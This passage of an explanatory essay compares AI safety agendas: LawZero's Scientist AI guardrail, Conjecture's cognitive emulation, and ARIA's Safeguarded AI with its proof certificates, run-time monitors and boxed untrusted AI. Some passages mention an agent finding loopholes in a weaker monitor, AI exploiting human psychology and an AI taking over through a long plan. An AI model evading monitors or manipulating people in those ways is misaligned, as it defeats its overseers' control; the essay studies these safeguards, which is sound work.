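Wiblin suggested to Bengio that the large companies might build a superintelligent agent anyway and dismiss his work as a distraction they had no time for. Bengio expects that LawZero could produce an early guardrail fairly quickly by fine-tuning an existing model, though without the mathematical guarantees. He said a safe agent "might take more years than months", and he could not promise that any of this work would be ready in time. But he thinks it would be irrational not to try if there is even a 1 per cent chance that everyone will die.

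This is a good reason to do some of the work, but it doesn't show how much to do. Wiblin described a view of the choice that many safety researchers hold. If the chance of disaster is 50 per cent, and improving today's methods could cut it by 40 percentage points, then a perfect alternative could cut it by only 10 more. Bengio replied that people can do both, and that developing the alternative would cost a fraction of what companies now spend. His case is stronger if few people are working on alternatives, because the value of one more researcher depends on how much others have already done, as well as on how much the risk could be reduced in total.

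Bengio expects training a Scientist AI to cost about as much as training an ordinary model, since only the objective and the data preparation differ. Used as a guardrail, it would be a second model alongside the agent. Wiblin suggested that this would double the computing cost, and Bengio said that was roughly right, but added that a guardrail might need less computation because it specialises in predicting harm. That possibility is hard to reconcile with his warning that an agent could find loopholes in a monitor less capable than itself.

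The agent would probably need as much computation as the best existing models, which Bengio said his nonprofit, LawZero, could not afford. He thought that hundreds of millions of dollars would pay for a proof of concept, but that a full-scale model would take billions. LawZero has since secured hundreds of millions.

He described two experiments for the proof of concept. In one, LawZero would train small models, with fewer than about 10 billion weights, from scratch and compare each with an open model of the same size trained on the same data. In the other, it would fine-tune a larger existing model and measure whether deception declines as fine-tuning continues. LawZero has already had trouble with the second, because most of the open models it tried did worse on standard benchmarks after a little fine-tuning on anything. Bengio suspects their developers had fitted them to the tests. A lower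 score after Scientist AI training might therefore not mean the model had become less capable. To check, LawZero could give a copy of the model the same amount of ordinary fine-tuning and compare the two scores. Even a clear success would be evidence only about a predictor's honesty, so an agent would need its own tests.

Bengio believes his approach might even produce more capable systems, because it trains them to reason in a structured way. Wiblin was sceptical, since companies would presumably invest more in the approach if that were true. Bengio answered that companies didn't really understand it yet, partly because he had not published the mathematics. The mathematics has been public since July, so that reason no longer applies. Bengio also said that competition keeps companies focused on small improvements to what they already do, which may well still be true. He thought the first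 customers might come from fields such as banking or the military, where an unreliable agent can do a lot of damage.

### What would count as success

If non-agentic AI is the end state, success requires more than a sound Predictor, because anyone with access to it could build a loop like the shop's. People would have to refrain from doing so, and other developers would have to refrain from building dangerous agents. Someone would also have to show that the world was getting most of the benefits, which would be difficult without an agreed way to measure them.

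A guardrail has to meet a much more modest criterion, which is to make an agent safer than it would be without one. Testers could run the same agent on the same tasks with and without the guardrail, then count the harmful actions it prevented and the useful ones it blocked. This is the easiest of the criteria to check, and a fine-tuned model could meet it without any theorem. But a guardrail that cut the number of harmful actions from 100 to 10 would pass even if the remaining 10 included the worst. Testers would also have to repeat the comparison for each new agent, because a more capable one might find a way around the guardrail that earlier agents had missed.

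The Predictor would succeed as a research tool if it helped people learn whether safe superintelligent agents are possible, even if the answer was a well-supported "no". Scientists would have to check the reasoning themselves, since an honest Predictor can be mistaken.

If LawZero builds an agent from the Predictor, the criterion has to cover the whole agent, including its search for actions, its memory and what it does when the Guardrail blocks an action. The July theorem could supply at most one step of an argument that the agent meets the criterion. For the rucksack shop, a developer would also have to show that the search is unlikely to find something like the voucher, however many rounds it runs.

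## Cognitive emulation: systems whose abilities have known limits

LawZero wants its Predictor to be as intelligent as possible and relies on the Predictor's lack of goals for safety. Conjecture instead proposed limiting a system's intelligence. If engineers knew that a system could do no more than a capable person, people could supervise it much as they supervise each other, without first proving that it shared their goals.

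### Human steps and as little "Magic" as possible

In the February 2023 proposal, Conjecture said it wanted systems that are "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". A person might think, "If I take the knight, she takes my rook", and a system that reasoned this way would presumably make mistakes that other players recognise. A neural network may find an excellent move without anyone knowing how, and then play a bizarre one.

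Conjecture called computation that nobody understands "Magic". Developers usually make AI more capable by adding Magic. They train a larger network and find out afterwards what it can do. People were still discovering new abilities in GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, long after its release. Conjecture wanted to combine simpler parts that engineers understand, use black boxes only where necessary, and keep track of where each one is and why it is there.

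Conjecture proposed emulating human thinking rather than the brain itself. A component that adds up a bill could be ordinary code or a neural network, as long as it gives the result a person's reasoning would give and has no hidden extra behaviour (a "leak"), such as changing the customer's address. Conjecture compared this to the programming language Rust, which rules out certain memory errors except in code marked "unsafe", so reviewers know where to look. But Rust's compiler enforces that rule automatically, and no equivalent tool exists for finding leaks in a neural network.

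An amateur chess player commenting on Conjecture's post doubted that human thinking contains so little Magic. He said he looks only a few moves ahead and relies mostly on an opaque intuition trained by solving puzzles and playing games. He thought AlphaZero, a chess program built around a neural network, seemed to play the same way. Conjecture had already accepted that much human intuition counts as Magic, so an emulation of a chess player would have to include a black box or leave out much of what makes people good at chess. Conjecture would allow some Magic, as long as people could still put bounds on what the system can do. But this sets no separate limit on Magic, because engineers would have to bound the system's abilities before they could tell whether the amount was acceptable.

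### Why Conjecture called it a step

Conjecture argued that people have long experience with human-level abilities, and that laws and institutions implicitly depend on them. A law against fraud works partly because a fraudster can phone only so many people in a day, gets tired and fears prison. Conjecture added that institutions also rely on people's emotions, culture and wish to survive. But it expected to leave most emotions, values and desires out of its systems, which would make them easier to direct to new tasks. A system that doesn't fear prison lacks one of the reasons people obey the law. Conjecture did not specify which of these restraints it would keep.

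Conjecture doubted that human thinking would remain safe through 100,000 years of self-improvement, and did not claim that it was safe in all conditions. It also did not expect its systems to look after humanity's interests without supervision, and a careless or malicious user could still cause a disaster. The aim was to get from a world where disaster was certain to one where careful people could avoid it. Those people would then use the systems to speed up research on aligning AI that is much smarter than people, which is why Conjecture described cognitive emulation as a step toward that goal.

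### What "bounded" could mean

Conjecture never formally defined boundedness. The central idea is that people understand how a system works well enough to say in advance what it will be unable to do, rather than relying only on never having seen it do those things.

The claim "This system is no smarter than a person" is too vague to check because people's abilities vary widely. A better claim would be "Nobody can get this system to find a security flaw in our website within 1,000 attempts, even with access to the source code."

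Conjecture's texts also combine several kinds of limit, which need different evidence:

- **What the system can do.** A pocket calculator cannot write a letter, whoever is using it. To show a limit like this for a neural network, testers would have to try hard to bring out hidden abilities, or engineers would have to explain why the network cannot have them.
- **How it reasons.** A system might have to work in steps that a person could follow. An auditor can read the steps, but also has to check that they really produced the answer.
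- **What it is connected to.** A system without internet access cannot send an email, even if it could write a very persuasive one. Engineers can mostly check this from the permissions and the surrounding code.

A system can have one of these limits without the others. A calculator, for example, has very limited abilities but doesn't do long division the way a child does.

Making a system's reasoning readable does little to limit what the system can do. In 1936, Alan Turing described a computing machine modelled on a clerk with pencil and paper. Each step is trivial, such as reading one symbol and writing another, but with enough time and paper the machine can carry out any calculation that a modern computer can.

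Conjecture wrote that its designs would limit systems, then corrected this in a footnote to say that they would let the user limit them, making the systems "boundable" rather than "bounded". A user who can set a limit can presumably also remove it. In its July 2023 introduction, Conjecture made a stronger claim, calling cognitive emulation the only architecture it knew of that bounds a system's capabilities and makes it reason in ways people understand. It said developers would always have a clear overview of what the system could do, and users would have guarantees about what it would do and why. It gave no method for establishing those guarantees in the introduction.

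### The roadmap of December 2024

In *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*, Leahy and Alfour (2024) presented the agenda as a software engineering problem. They wanted computers to carry out the kind of instructions you could give an intern on a sheet of paper. They compared current AI to a notoriously messy database program whose engineers run millions of tests after every change because nobody understands the code. They argued that AI developers are worse off because they cannot test each part of a neural network separately.

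The plan had five phases, which overlapped in practice.

| Phase | What existed in December 2024 | What the phase had to achieve |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Infrastructure | Tactics, an online service for building and running AI programs | Let developers turn an experiment into a working product without struggling with databases and logins |
| 2. Language | CTAC, an early programming language with built-in access to language models | A full language with new commands for controlling AI |
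| 3. Horizontal scaling | Some debugging tools, not ready for wider release | Combine many simple parts and still understand the whole |
| 4. Vertical scaling | Internal research on fine-tuning | Teach a model chosen facts and predict what it will infer from them |
| 5. Cognitive emulation | Some early work | Programs that reason as people do and can solve large, real problems |

The first two phases produced tools that people could try. A developer could write a one-line program in Tactics that prompted a language model for a random fluffy mammal, and other software could use that program immediately. Planned commands in CTAC would let a program review its own recent steps or turn them into a reusable procedure.

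Phase 3 drew on Voyager, a system in which GPT-4 plays the computer game Minecraft by writing short programs and reusing them for harder tasks. People can read these programs before they run, watch them run, or study the record afterwards. Some of the programs were sensible, such as one for crafting a chest, but others were clumsy, such as a second version of a program for mining exactly five pieces of coal. Leahy and Alfour acknowledged that a similar system with control of a keyboard and mouse would have no bounds by default, but they thought it would need little more to be manageable, because people could read its programs and measure their complexity.

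That seems optimistic if the programs call a language model. Cyclomatic complexity, one measure they mention, counts the independent routes through a program. The program that asks for a fluffy mammal has only one route and would get the best possible score, but nearly all the computation happens inside the language model. Tactics let users switch between language models from different providers, so a program's abilities depended partly on black boxes that other companies had built.

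Phase 4 addressed this problem most directly. The speculative version was an Empty Language Model, which would first learn patterns of language and reasoning without facts. Engineers would then add facts one at a time and check what the model inferred from each. Conjecture couldn't afford to train one, so it fine-tuned existing models and tried to stop them from learning unwanted things, such as human psychology from code comments. Leahy and Alfour reported significant progress but gave no results.

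They set no pass mark for any phase. The one milestone they named for Phase 5 was to collect the tricks mathematicians use to find proofs and make them reusable in software on a large scale. Reaching it would show that the programs were useful, but it would not show what the programs could not do.

### The end of the Conjecture project

Conjecture was a for-profit company that had raised about $10 million from venture capitalists by mid-2023. According to its website, its backers included Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Its home page has listed the roadmap and two Tactics tutorials, all from December 2024, as its latest articles. The tutorials explain how to build a web app and a text-based game.

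In March 2026, Leahy announced in a retrospective that the project was winding down and that he was joining ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence. His profile on ControlAI's site, *Connor Leahy*, lists him as its US Executive Director and says he now focuses on policy. One of the roadmap's assumptions was that the world would choose not to go straight for superintelligence, and Leahy has moved from the engineering to working on that choice. Conjecture does not appear to have announced completing any of the later phases.

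### A parking appeal in twenty steps

The idea can still be assessed, since another team could take it up. Suppose a small firm helps drivers to appeal against parking fines, and an employee needs about an hour for each appeal. (The firm and its figures are invented.) Its cognitive emulation follows the same steps as the employee:

- Steps 1–5: open the file, read the ticket, copy out its details, find the driver's photographs and read the driver's account.
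- Steps 6–10: look up the parking rule for the street, compare it with the sign in the photographs, check the time on the ticket, list possible grounds for appeal and cross out any that the evidence doesn't support.
- Steps 11–15: choose the strongest ground, draft the letter, attach the evidence, check each statement against the file and correct mistakes.
- Steps 16–20: check the deadline, fill in the tribunal's form, get a supervisor's approval, send the appeal and record the result.

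Ordinary code can check the deadline and fill in the form. Reading the photographs and drafting the letter need a neural network, so the engineers mark those steps as Magic. If the system reports that a tree hid a sign, the supervisor can look for the tree in the photograph.

This is an improvement on a chatbot that produces a finished letter from a single request, because errors are easier to find and the firm can correct one step without retraining everything. The system's connections are also clearly limited, since it can send letters only to the tribunal.

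Its abilities are less clear. The network that drafts the letter may also be able to write a computer virus. None of the twenty steps involves writing one, but that limits how the firm uses the network, not what the network can do. The firm would have better grounds for saying the system can't write a virus if it used a small network trained only on appeal letters. Conjecture recommended this kind of specialised model in its 2023 introduction.

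### A thousand fast copies

One commenter on Conjecture's post argued that a thousand human-level systems running at a thousand times human speed would amount to a completely different AI system. In one hour, they could do a million hours of human work, or about 500 years of full-time employment.

If the parking firm ran its system this way, it could prepare a million appeals an hour. A tribunal that decides 50,000 appeals a year would receive a year's work in three minutes. The council might have to stop issuing fines, even if every letter was honest and well argued. No single employee could have caused this, and the problem doesn't appear in any of the twenty steps.

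Ordinary mistakes would multiply too. If each step goes wrong once in a thousand times, about 2 per cent of appeals contain an error. An employee who prepares eight appeals a day would produce a faulty one about every six days, while the copies would produce about 20,000 faulty appeals an hour. Human-like mistakes are tolerable partly because people make them slowly enough for others to notice.

The copies could also acquire an ability that no single copy has. Step 20 records the result of each appeal. After a few hundred thousand results, a simple comparison might produce a table of which phrases persuade which judges, and the copies could choose their wording accordingly. Anyone could read the table, but the firm would be better at influencing the tribunal than any lawyer, and nobody would have predicted this from watching one copy work.

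Step 18 could prevent all of this only by limiting how many appeals the firm files, since a supervisor has to approve each one. If each approval takes five minutes, a supervisor can approve twelve an hour, and checking a million an hour would take more than 80,000 supervisors. With one supervisor, the firm could keep the check and file twelve appeals an hour, which would make most of the copies pointless, or it could drop the check.

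The check limits how many appeals the whole system can file, but it would limit an ordinary chatbot to the same number. The limit would come from the system's connections rather than from cognitive emulation, which would help the supervisor notice a bad appeal.

Conjecture might answer that nobody should run its systems this way. Its 2023 introduction ruled out swarms and autonomous agents, and the commenter had heard from a Conjecture employee that the system would be safe to run at human speed. The commenter replied that a single system working at human speed is no more useful than hiring someone. This is a serious problem for the agenda because Conjecture also hoped that its systems would vastly accelerate alignment research. A developer could choose something in between, such as twenty copies at five times human speed. These would do the work of a hundred researchers, a number that universities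 know how to supervise. It is unclear whether that would be enough to solve alignment in time, or whether a developer would keep to that limit if it could run the equivalent of a million researchers.

### Other objections from the forum

Several commenters on Conjecture's post said it described a wish, not a research plan. One asked for a concrete research path. Another pointed out that building a system from several components doesn't automatically make it easier to understand or control, so Conjecture would have to demonstrate those benefits for a particular design. Conjecture's only answer in the post was that it was withholding technical details. The roadmap partly addressed these criticisms almost two years later by including actual tools, but it didn't show that a finished system would have the promised limits. Secrecy may have been sensible if the methods could also make AI more powerful,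 but it prevented outsiders from checking them.

Other commenters questioned the human standard. Making AI safe for the same reasons that people are safe requires knowing those reasons. The limits of human ability aren't fixed either. One commenter observed that people became surprisingly good at arithmetic once they had a better way of writing numbers, and that some people can probably talk their way past a guard. An AI with purely human skills might do that too. Conjecture had already said in a footnote that it did not consider people inherently aligned, and that the advantage was being familiar with the conditions in which they behave acceptably. That is reasonable for a system that works under those conditions, but much of it doesn't apply to one that never sleeps and can copy itself.

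A commenter with a background in neuroscience defended the approach, arguing that engineers have more control over software than over people. They can edit it, erase its memory, restore an earlier version and run it through thousands of test situations. These are real advantages, but engineers also have them with ordinary language models.

Many doubted that Conjecture could compete. One thought that cognitive emulation would be harder to build than general AI and resembled older methods that deep learning had overtaken. The neuroscientist expected the project to take 10 to 15 years and dangerous AI to arrive within about five. He estimated that finishing the project in two or three years would take hundreds or thousands of people and at least hundreds of millions of dollars. But he was thinking of a system modelled on the brain's circuits, which Conjecture had said it was not trying to build,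 so his figures may be too high.

Conjecture conceded in another footnote that its path was slower. It compared AlphaZero with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, which needed a great deal of specialised human work and was far weaker. By that comparison, a developer who chose cognitive emulation would expect to lose to one who didn't, unless customers valued reliability enough or governments restrained the competition. Leahy and Alfour later explicitly assumed such restraint.

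### How someone might test boundedness

The proposal, the introduction and the roadmap contain no test of boundedness with a stated pass mark. The closest is a rule of thumb in the proposal, where Conjecture wrote that one should be able to replace the people in any scheme with cognitive emulations without drastically changing how the scheme behaves. Conjecture called this a good litmus test for whether a developer was really building cognitive emulations.

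The parking firm could try it by replacing one employee for a month. If employees win between 40 and 60 per cent of their appeals and the system wins 95 per cent, the system is doing something they can't. Someone would still have to decide how large a difference counts as drastic. A normal result would reveal little about abilities that parking appeals don't require, such as writing a virus.

A stricter test would check the engineers' predictions. Before trying the system, they would list 1,000 tasks and predict which ones it could not do. Independent testers would then try to get it to do those tasks, using extra tools, unusual instructions and further training. The same engineers would also make predictions about an ordinary language model of similar ability. If testers could get the cognitive emulation to do 2 per cent of the tasks the engineers had ruled out, compared with 20 per cent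 for the ordinary model, the design would have made abilities more predictable, although the 2 per cent could still include the virus.

Testers would need to repeat this whenever the system gained a new tool or its owner ran more copies, because even a correct prediction that one copy cannot overwhelm the tribunal would not show that a thousand copies cannot.

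## Safeguarded AI as first planned: the verified gatekeeper

Conjecture promised systems with known limits but never explained how to prove those limits. The first version of Safeguarded AI depended almost entirely on proof. Before an AI system could help run a power grid, for example, a computer would have to check a mathematical argument that the risk of failure was below an agreed level.

David Dalrymple set out the plan in February 2024 in his programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI: constructing guaranteed safety*. ARIA launched the £59 million programme that April and compared its intended guarantees to the safety standards of nuclear power and passenger aviation, according to The Next Web's *‘British DARPA’ to build AI gatekeepers for ‘quantitative safety guarantees’* (2024).

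Dalrymple wanted to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. He split the programme into three technical areas, each meant to refute a sceptical claim.

- Scaffolding was for the claim that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world. Teams would build a proof checker, along with software that let experts such as grid engineers write models and specifications without being mathematicians.
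- Machine learning was for the claim that provably safe AI could never compete with the ordinary kind. A team would train a controller for an important, complex system and prove a limit on its risk. In simulation, the controller would also have to outperform controllers that had no such proof. ARIA's call for proposals of April 2025 offered a single non-profit £18 million for this work, though ARIA later turned the area over to applications.
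- Applications was for the claim that nobody would use such systems. At least one organisation would have to run one in its everyday operations.

The scaffolding would be open source so that anyone could check a certificate. Dalrymple wanted to keep the machine-learning work secret because a method for making AI obey any specification would also make it obey a criminal's.

### Grading the three components

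Dalrymple, Bengio and colleagues published the general framework, Guaranteed Safe AI, in May 2024. Bengio also became scientific director of the Safeguarded AI programme.

The framework consists of a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The specification ψ takes a policy π (the rule by which the AI acts) and a world model m, and gives a number between 0 and 1. For a power grid, ψ(π, m) could be the probability, according to m, that the controller π lets the frequency leave its limits. The verifier calculates or estimates this number. The system qualifies if the result is in a range people have agreed to accept, such as 0 to 0.000001.

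Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if someone managed to build it.

| Component | Lowest level | Levels in between | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: no model, only assumptions hidden in the training data | 1: a trained black-box simulator; 2: machine-learned causal models that people can test against scientific ones; 3: causal models that experts have fully audited; 4: models with a proof that they simplify the laws of physics correctly | 5: no model, because the specification covers every possible world |
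| Safety specification | 0: none | 1: human judges' intuitions; 2: ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets; 3: handwritten rules for limited properties; 4: logic that uses neural networks to recognise human concepts; 5: parts that AI writes and people audit; 6: handwritten rules for comprehensive properties | 7: everything people might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 1–3: increasingly systematic tests; 4–5: automated searches for failures; 6–7: searches that would cover every input if they ran for ever; 8: searches with known coverage after a finite time; 9: a limit that the true probability of failure cannot exceed | 10: the same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

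The lowest level of the world-model scale has no world model, while the highest, level 5, doesn't need one because its proofs hold in every possible world. The earlier proof that a bill-splitting app collects the right total belongs at level 5. A power grid can't have a proof like that, because in some possible world lightning strikes every power line at once.

Dalrymple and colleagues say that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or higher. But a good verifier can't make up for a poor world model. With a level 9 verifier and a level 1 world model, a company would have a rigorous proof about a simulator that nobody understands.

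A project can mix levels, using precise models of its machinery and cruder ones of people. It also doesn't need a specification for every part. Engineers may have no formal definition of a good forecast for a neural network that predicts electricity demand, but they can still specify what the grid as a whole must do.

### From the engineers' model to a running controller

Suppose a company wants an AI system to keep a power grid's frequency close to 50 Hz by charging and discharging batteries. The frequency falls when demand exceeds supply and rises when supply exceeds demand. Under Dalrymple's plan, the company would follow five steps.

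1. Engineers describe the grid in the programme's modelling language. AI assistants extract data from spreadsheets and drawings and suggest equations, and people review every change.
2. The people affected agree on an acceptable risk, and the engineers write it down as a formal specification.
3. A more powerful AI trains the controller and searches for a proof certificate. If it finds a situation in which the controller breaks the specification, that situation goes back into the training.
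4. A proof checker, which is itself formally verified, accepts or rejects the certificate.
5. If the checker accepts it, the company deploys the controller with a run-time monitor and a backup controller.

Dalrymple limited the assistants in step 1 to roughly human ability so that experts could follow and correct their work. The AI in step 3 could be far more capable than any person, because nobody would have to trust its claims. ARIA's 2025 call described this AI as unsafe to deploy directly and proposed keeping it in a secure "box". Its certificate would have to show that its solution was both correct and unique, presumably because an AI with many correct controllers to choose from could pick one with a flaw that the specification doesn't mention.

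The monitor compares incoming data with the world model. If the grid stops behaving as the model predicts, the proof may no longer apply, and the backup takes over. Dalrymple and colleagues note that simply switching off the AI may be dangerous, as it would be if the AI were driving a car.

The backup controller only has to be safe. For the grid, it might follow a simple rule that releases more battery power as the frequency falls. In one design that Dalrymple cites, a fast verifier checks each of the AI's commands and allows it only if the backup would be very likely to bring the grid to a safe state afterwards. If the check fails or takes too long, the backup takes over immediately. This should work because the verifier approved the previous command only after checking that the backup could recover from the resulting state.

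### A certificate for the grid

Suppose a power station fails and the grid's frequency drops to 49.8 Hz. According to the specification, the chance that the frequency leaves the range from 49.5 to 50.5 Hz before it returns to 50 Hz must be at most one in a million.

In the world model, the frequency changes by 0.05 Hz every second. With the AI in charge, it rises ten times in eleven and falls one time in eleven. The episode ends when the frequency gets back to 50, so only the lower limit matters, and the engineers cautiously count 49.5 itself as unsafe. (The model is invented and much simpler than a real one.)

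The certificate is a function V that assigns a number to each frequency. Here V is 1 at 49.5 Hz and shrinks to a tenth of its value with each step up, so it is 0.1 at 49.55, 0.01 at 49.6 and one in a million at 49.8. It has to meet four conditions:

- V is never negative.
- V is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
- V never rises on average from one step to the next.
- V is at most one in a million at the start.

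The third condition takes the most work to check. At 49.7 Hz, for example, V is 0.0001. The frequency then either falls to 49.65 Hz, with probability 1/11, where V is 0.001, or rises to 49.75 Hz, with probability 10/11, where V is 0.00001. The average value of V after the step is (0.001 + 10 × 0.00001) / 11 = 0.0001, the same as before.

An example with ten million power-station failures shows why this limits the risk. V starts each episode at one in a million, so the starting values add up to 10. No step raises V on average, so the expected total at the end is still at most 10. Every episode that ends at 49.5 Hz adds 1 to that total, and no episode reduces it, because V is never negative. The expected number of episodes that end at 49.5 Hz is therefore at most 10, a rate of one in a million.

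This is a case of Ville's inequality, which the French mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939. For any function that is never negative and never rises on average,

probability that V ever reaches 1 ≤ V at the start.

In this model, the exact risk is 0.9999 in a million, so the certificate overstates it only slightly. A valid certificate may overstate the risk by much more than this but can't understate it.

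The check doesn't depend on how the AI found V. The checker confirms V's value at the start and at 49.5 Hz, confirms that V is never negative, and calculates nine averages, one for each frequency from 49.55 to 49.95 Hz. A person with a calculator could do this in a few minutes. If the frequency had dropped to 49.75 Hz instead, V would start at ten in a million and the checker would reject the certificate. The company would then need a better controller or more batteries.

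A real grid is much harder to check. Its frequency can take any value, and its state includes every generator and battery. The controller is a neural network, so the checker also has to establish how the network's commands affect the frequency in the model. Dalrymple hoped to divide the possible states into a finite number of regions and, for each region, prove a bound that holds for every state in it.

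### Errors in the world model

If the frequency falls one time in six, rather than one time in eleven as the engineers thought, the risk of reaching 49.5 Hz is about 64 in a million. The proof is still valid, but the risk is about 64 times what the specification allows.

The monitor might not detect this discrepancy for a long time. In 110 seconds of recovery, the model predicts about 10 falls, but the real grid would produce about 18. Each recovery lasts about six seconds, so collecting that much data would take about 20 power-station failures.

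Dalrymple and colleagues recommend including such doubts in the model. The engineers could write that the chance of a fall is anything up to one in six, and the checker would have to confirm the third condition for the worst case. This is safer but makes the controller less useful, because the company could certify it only for failures that leave the frequency at 49.95 Hz or higher. The failure in the example, which took the frequency down to 49.8 Hz, would not be covered.

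### Harms that nobody specified

The controller could also raise the frequency by cutting off a hospital, because less demand has the same effect as more supply. If the specification mentions only frequency, the certificate is still valid. The engineers can add a rule about hospitals, but they may forget people who rely on medical equipment at home.

Dalrymple's thesis includes an example of a more general specification, which requires a probability below one in 10,000 that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. This works for a system that adds something new. But if the AI is the only thing keeping the grid running, doing nothing causes a blackout. The AI could then cut off the hospital without breaking the rule, because the hospital would have lost power anyway. The engineers would instead have to compare the AI with the controller it replaced.

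Dalrymple and colleagues also sketch a definition of harm that allows for this. An event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default, and a different event would have led to a better one. Somebody still has to choose the default. A ten-minute power cut is a harm if the default is an uninterrupted supply, but it may not be if the default is a typical winter with several power cuts. Dalrymple and colleagues call the definition a starting point and accept that using it in a complex world model would be challenging.

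### People as part of the system

Suppose the controller can also offer households cheap electricity at certain times. If a million car owners respond by switching on 7-kilowatt chargers in the same minute, demand rises by 7 gigawatts, as much as several large power stations produce. The engineers can't calculate from the laws of physics whether car owners will respond this way.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing what people might do, without assigning probabilities, and requiring the proof to cover everything on the list. The result then depends heavily on the list. If it includes a million cars charging at once, there may be no controller that can pass. If it leaves that out, the guarantee won't apply when it happens, and the controller itself might cause it by making a very attractive offer.

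The grid's operators are part of the system too. If the monitor raises a false alarm every night, they may well start to ignore it.

### Objections to guarantees about the physical world

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs concern symbols, so the best anyone can get is a guarantee about a rough approximation of the world over a short period. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to make sure that bugs in the landing software would not cause a failure, but the tool gave no assurance about the landing itself. According to figures he cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about 20 per cent of the risk. Perfect software would therefore reduce the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 per cent.

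Dickson also says that supporters of the framework expect proofs of a zero failure rate. In a reply to the post, Agustin Martinez Suñe called this inaccurate, because the 2024 paper allows specifications that limit the probability of harm. He is right about the paper, and the grid specification is one example. But Dickson's main objection still stands, because a proof that the chance of harm is below one in a million depends on the world model just as much as a proof that harm will never happen.

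The critics' case is strongest in biology. Dickson thinks that proving a new virus harmless to people would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Zac Hatfield-Dodds says in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that such proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

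One reader of Dickson's post replied that the paper makes a narrower proposal, for DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. A machine could do that by comparing each order with a list of known pathogens, without simulating anyone. But Dickson's criticism seems fair when applied to the paper's more ambitious idea, an AI that would verify, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful uses is below a set limit.

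Dalrymple and colleagues have another reply to the claim that the world is too complex to model. They argue that an AI that could take over through a long and complicated plan would have to predict the world well, so if AI can be that dangerous, accurate enough models must be possible. This is only partly convincing, because the AI would only have to model what matters to its own plan, while a safety guarantee has to cover every way the AI could cause harm. A model that works for an AI may also be one that no human expert can audit.

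Dickson expects AI to help find proofs, but he thinks building the models and gathering data for them will be harder. Experts have worked on both for decades, so he doubts that human-level AI would help enough. If the work needs superintelligence, the guarantees will come only after the dangerous AI already exists. This objection applies less to Dalrymple's plan than to the general framework, because he looked for applications that scientists already understood well, such as power grids, which have many parts but work in ways engineers know.

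Buyers also need to know that a proof applies to the machine they are using. Dickson thinks checking this for a DNA synthesiser would take intensive and continuous inspection. Someone using a chatbot over the internet could not inspect it at all. Dalrymple noted that cryptography might let rivals verify each other's systems without trusting one another, but they would still have to check that the verified network was the one in use. This objection matters less for a grid, because a regulator can visit its control room.

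Nora Ammann, who also worked on the 2024 paper, answered Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. One commenter on her post liked run-time monitoring but said it would be pointless if the guarantee were real. Monitoring is still useful when the guarantee depends on a world model, which may be wrong, just as a lift with a certified cable still needs an emergency brake. The comment works better as an objection to the word "guaranteed", which many people will take to mean that nothing can go wrong.

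Ammann's reply also described the approach as suited to AI systems that may be unsafe to talk to because they could exploit human psychology. A commenter asked how anyone could write a model of human psychology that was certain to cover every weakness. The commenter also asked what share of economically valuable work would remain if such AI were used only for tasks with formally checkable solutions. Battery control could qualify because the boxed AI never has to persuade anyone, but medical advice probably couldn't.

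Hatfield-Dodds also thinks formally verified tools could not compete with generally capable AI. He broadly supports using AI to build such tools, but not as a substitute for other safety work. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that the cost per system should fall because developers could reuse specifications and verification methods. That would help most in industries that already have to prove their equipment is safe, and less in markets where customers accept a chatbot that is usually right.

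### What would have counted as success

A single AI system counted as a success if the checker accepted a certificate showing that the probability of an unsafe outcome was below the agreed limit for every starting condition in the world model. Anyone with the model, the controller and the certificate could repeat the check.

Dalrymple wanted the programme to produce a convincing demonstration in at least one narrow field. The AI had to beat existing operations on performance and robustness, in a field where full use was estimated to be worth billions of pounds. He thought that success in any one of the three technical areas would be valuable, and that success in all three would show a practical path to safe and very powerful AI. He also hoped it would help bring about the international consensus on gatekeepers. Under the 2025 timetable, ARIA would choose two to four applications in July 2026,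 and teams would deliver products or pilot projects by the end of 2027.

This criterion is fairly easy to check, because a company can run the old and new controllers on the same problems and compare the results. But the machine-learning team only had to show its improvement in simulation. If the simulator used the same world model as the proof, the test would not reveal mistakes in that model. An independent simulator would make the comparison more convincing.

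Dalrymple also preferred fields that were predictable and had an existing controller to compare with. That is sensible for a first demonstration, but it would make success with a grid weak evidence that the method could work for biology.

Even a pilot on a real grid could not confirm the one-in-a-million limit, since that would take about three million power-station failures without an incident. The company would have to rely on the certificate and the engineers' model of the grid.

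## Safeguarded AI after 2025: tools and proofs for specific systems

ARIA paid a few teams to prepare proposals for the £18 million machine-learning grant by 1 October 2025, but then cancelled the competition. In May 2026, Ammann's new thesis also dropped the gatekeeper plan.

### Why the first plan ended

Dalrymple explained the cancellation in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview from 28 November. Every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected, and he now thought ordinary models would soon acquire many of the abilities that the £18 million was meant to develop. When he told colleagues that he would probably choose none of the applicants, ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping immediately.

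The money went to the programme's tools instead. Dalrymple had designed them for physical systems such as power grids, but he now wanted them to cover software, computer chips and groups of AI agents too.

Better general models are a good reason not to fund a specialised model that searches for proofs. But the machine-learning team also had to show that a controller with a proof could outperform controllers without one, and better general models don't show whether it can. ARIA later also cancelled the planned call for real-world trials in physical systems.

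Dalrymple hopes that AI companies will train their models on the open-source tools. A company could reward a model for writing code with a proof that the checker accepts. This reward is harder to cheat than an ordinary test, because the proof has to cover every case. Training this way would also make the companies' models more capable, which is a surprising aim given that their progress had just overtaken the plan.

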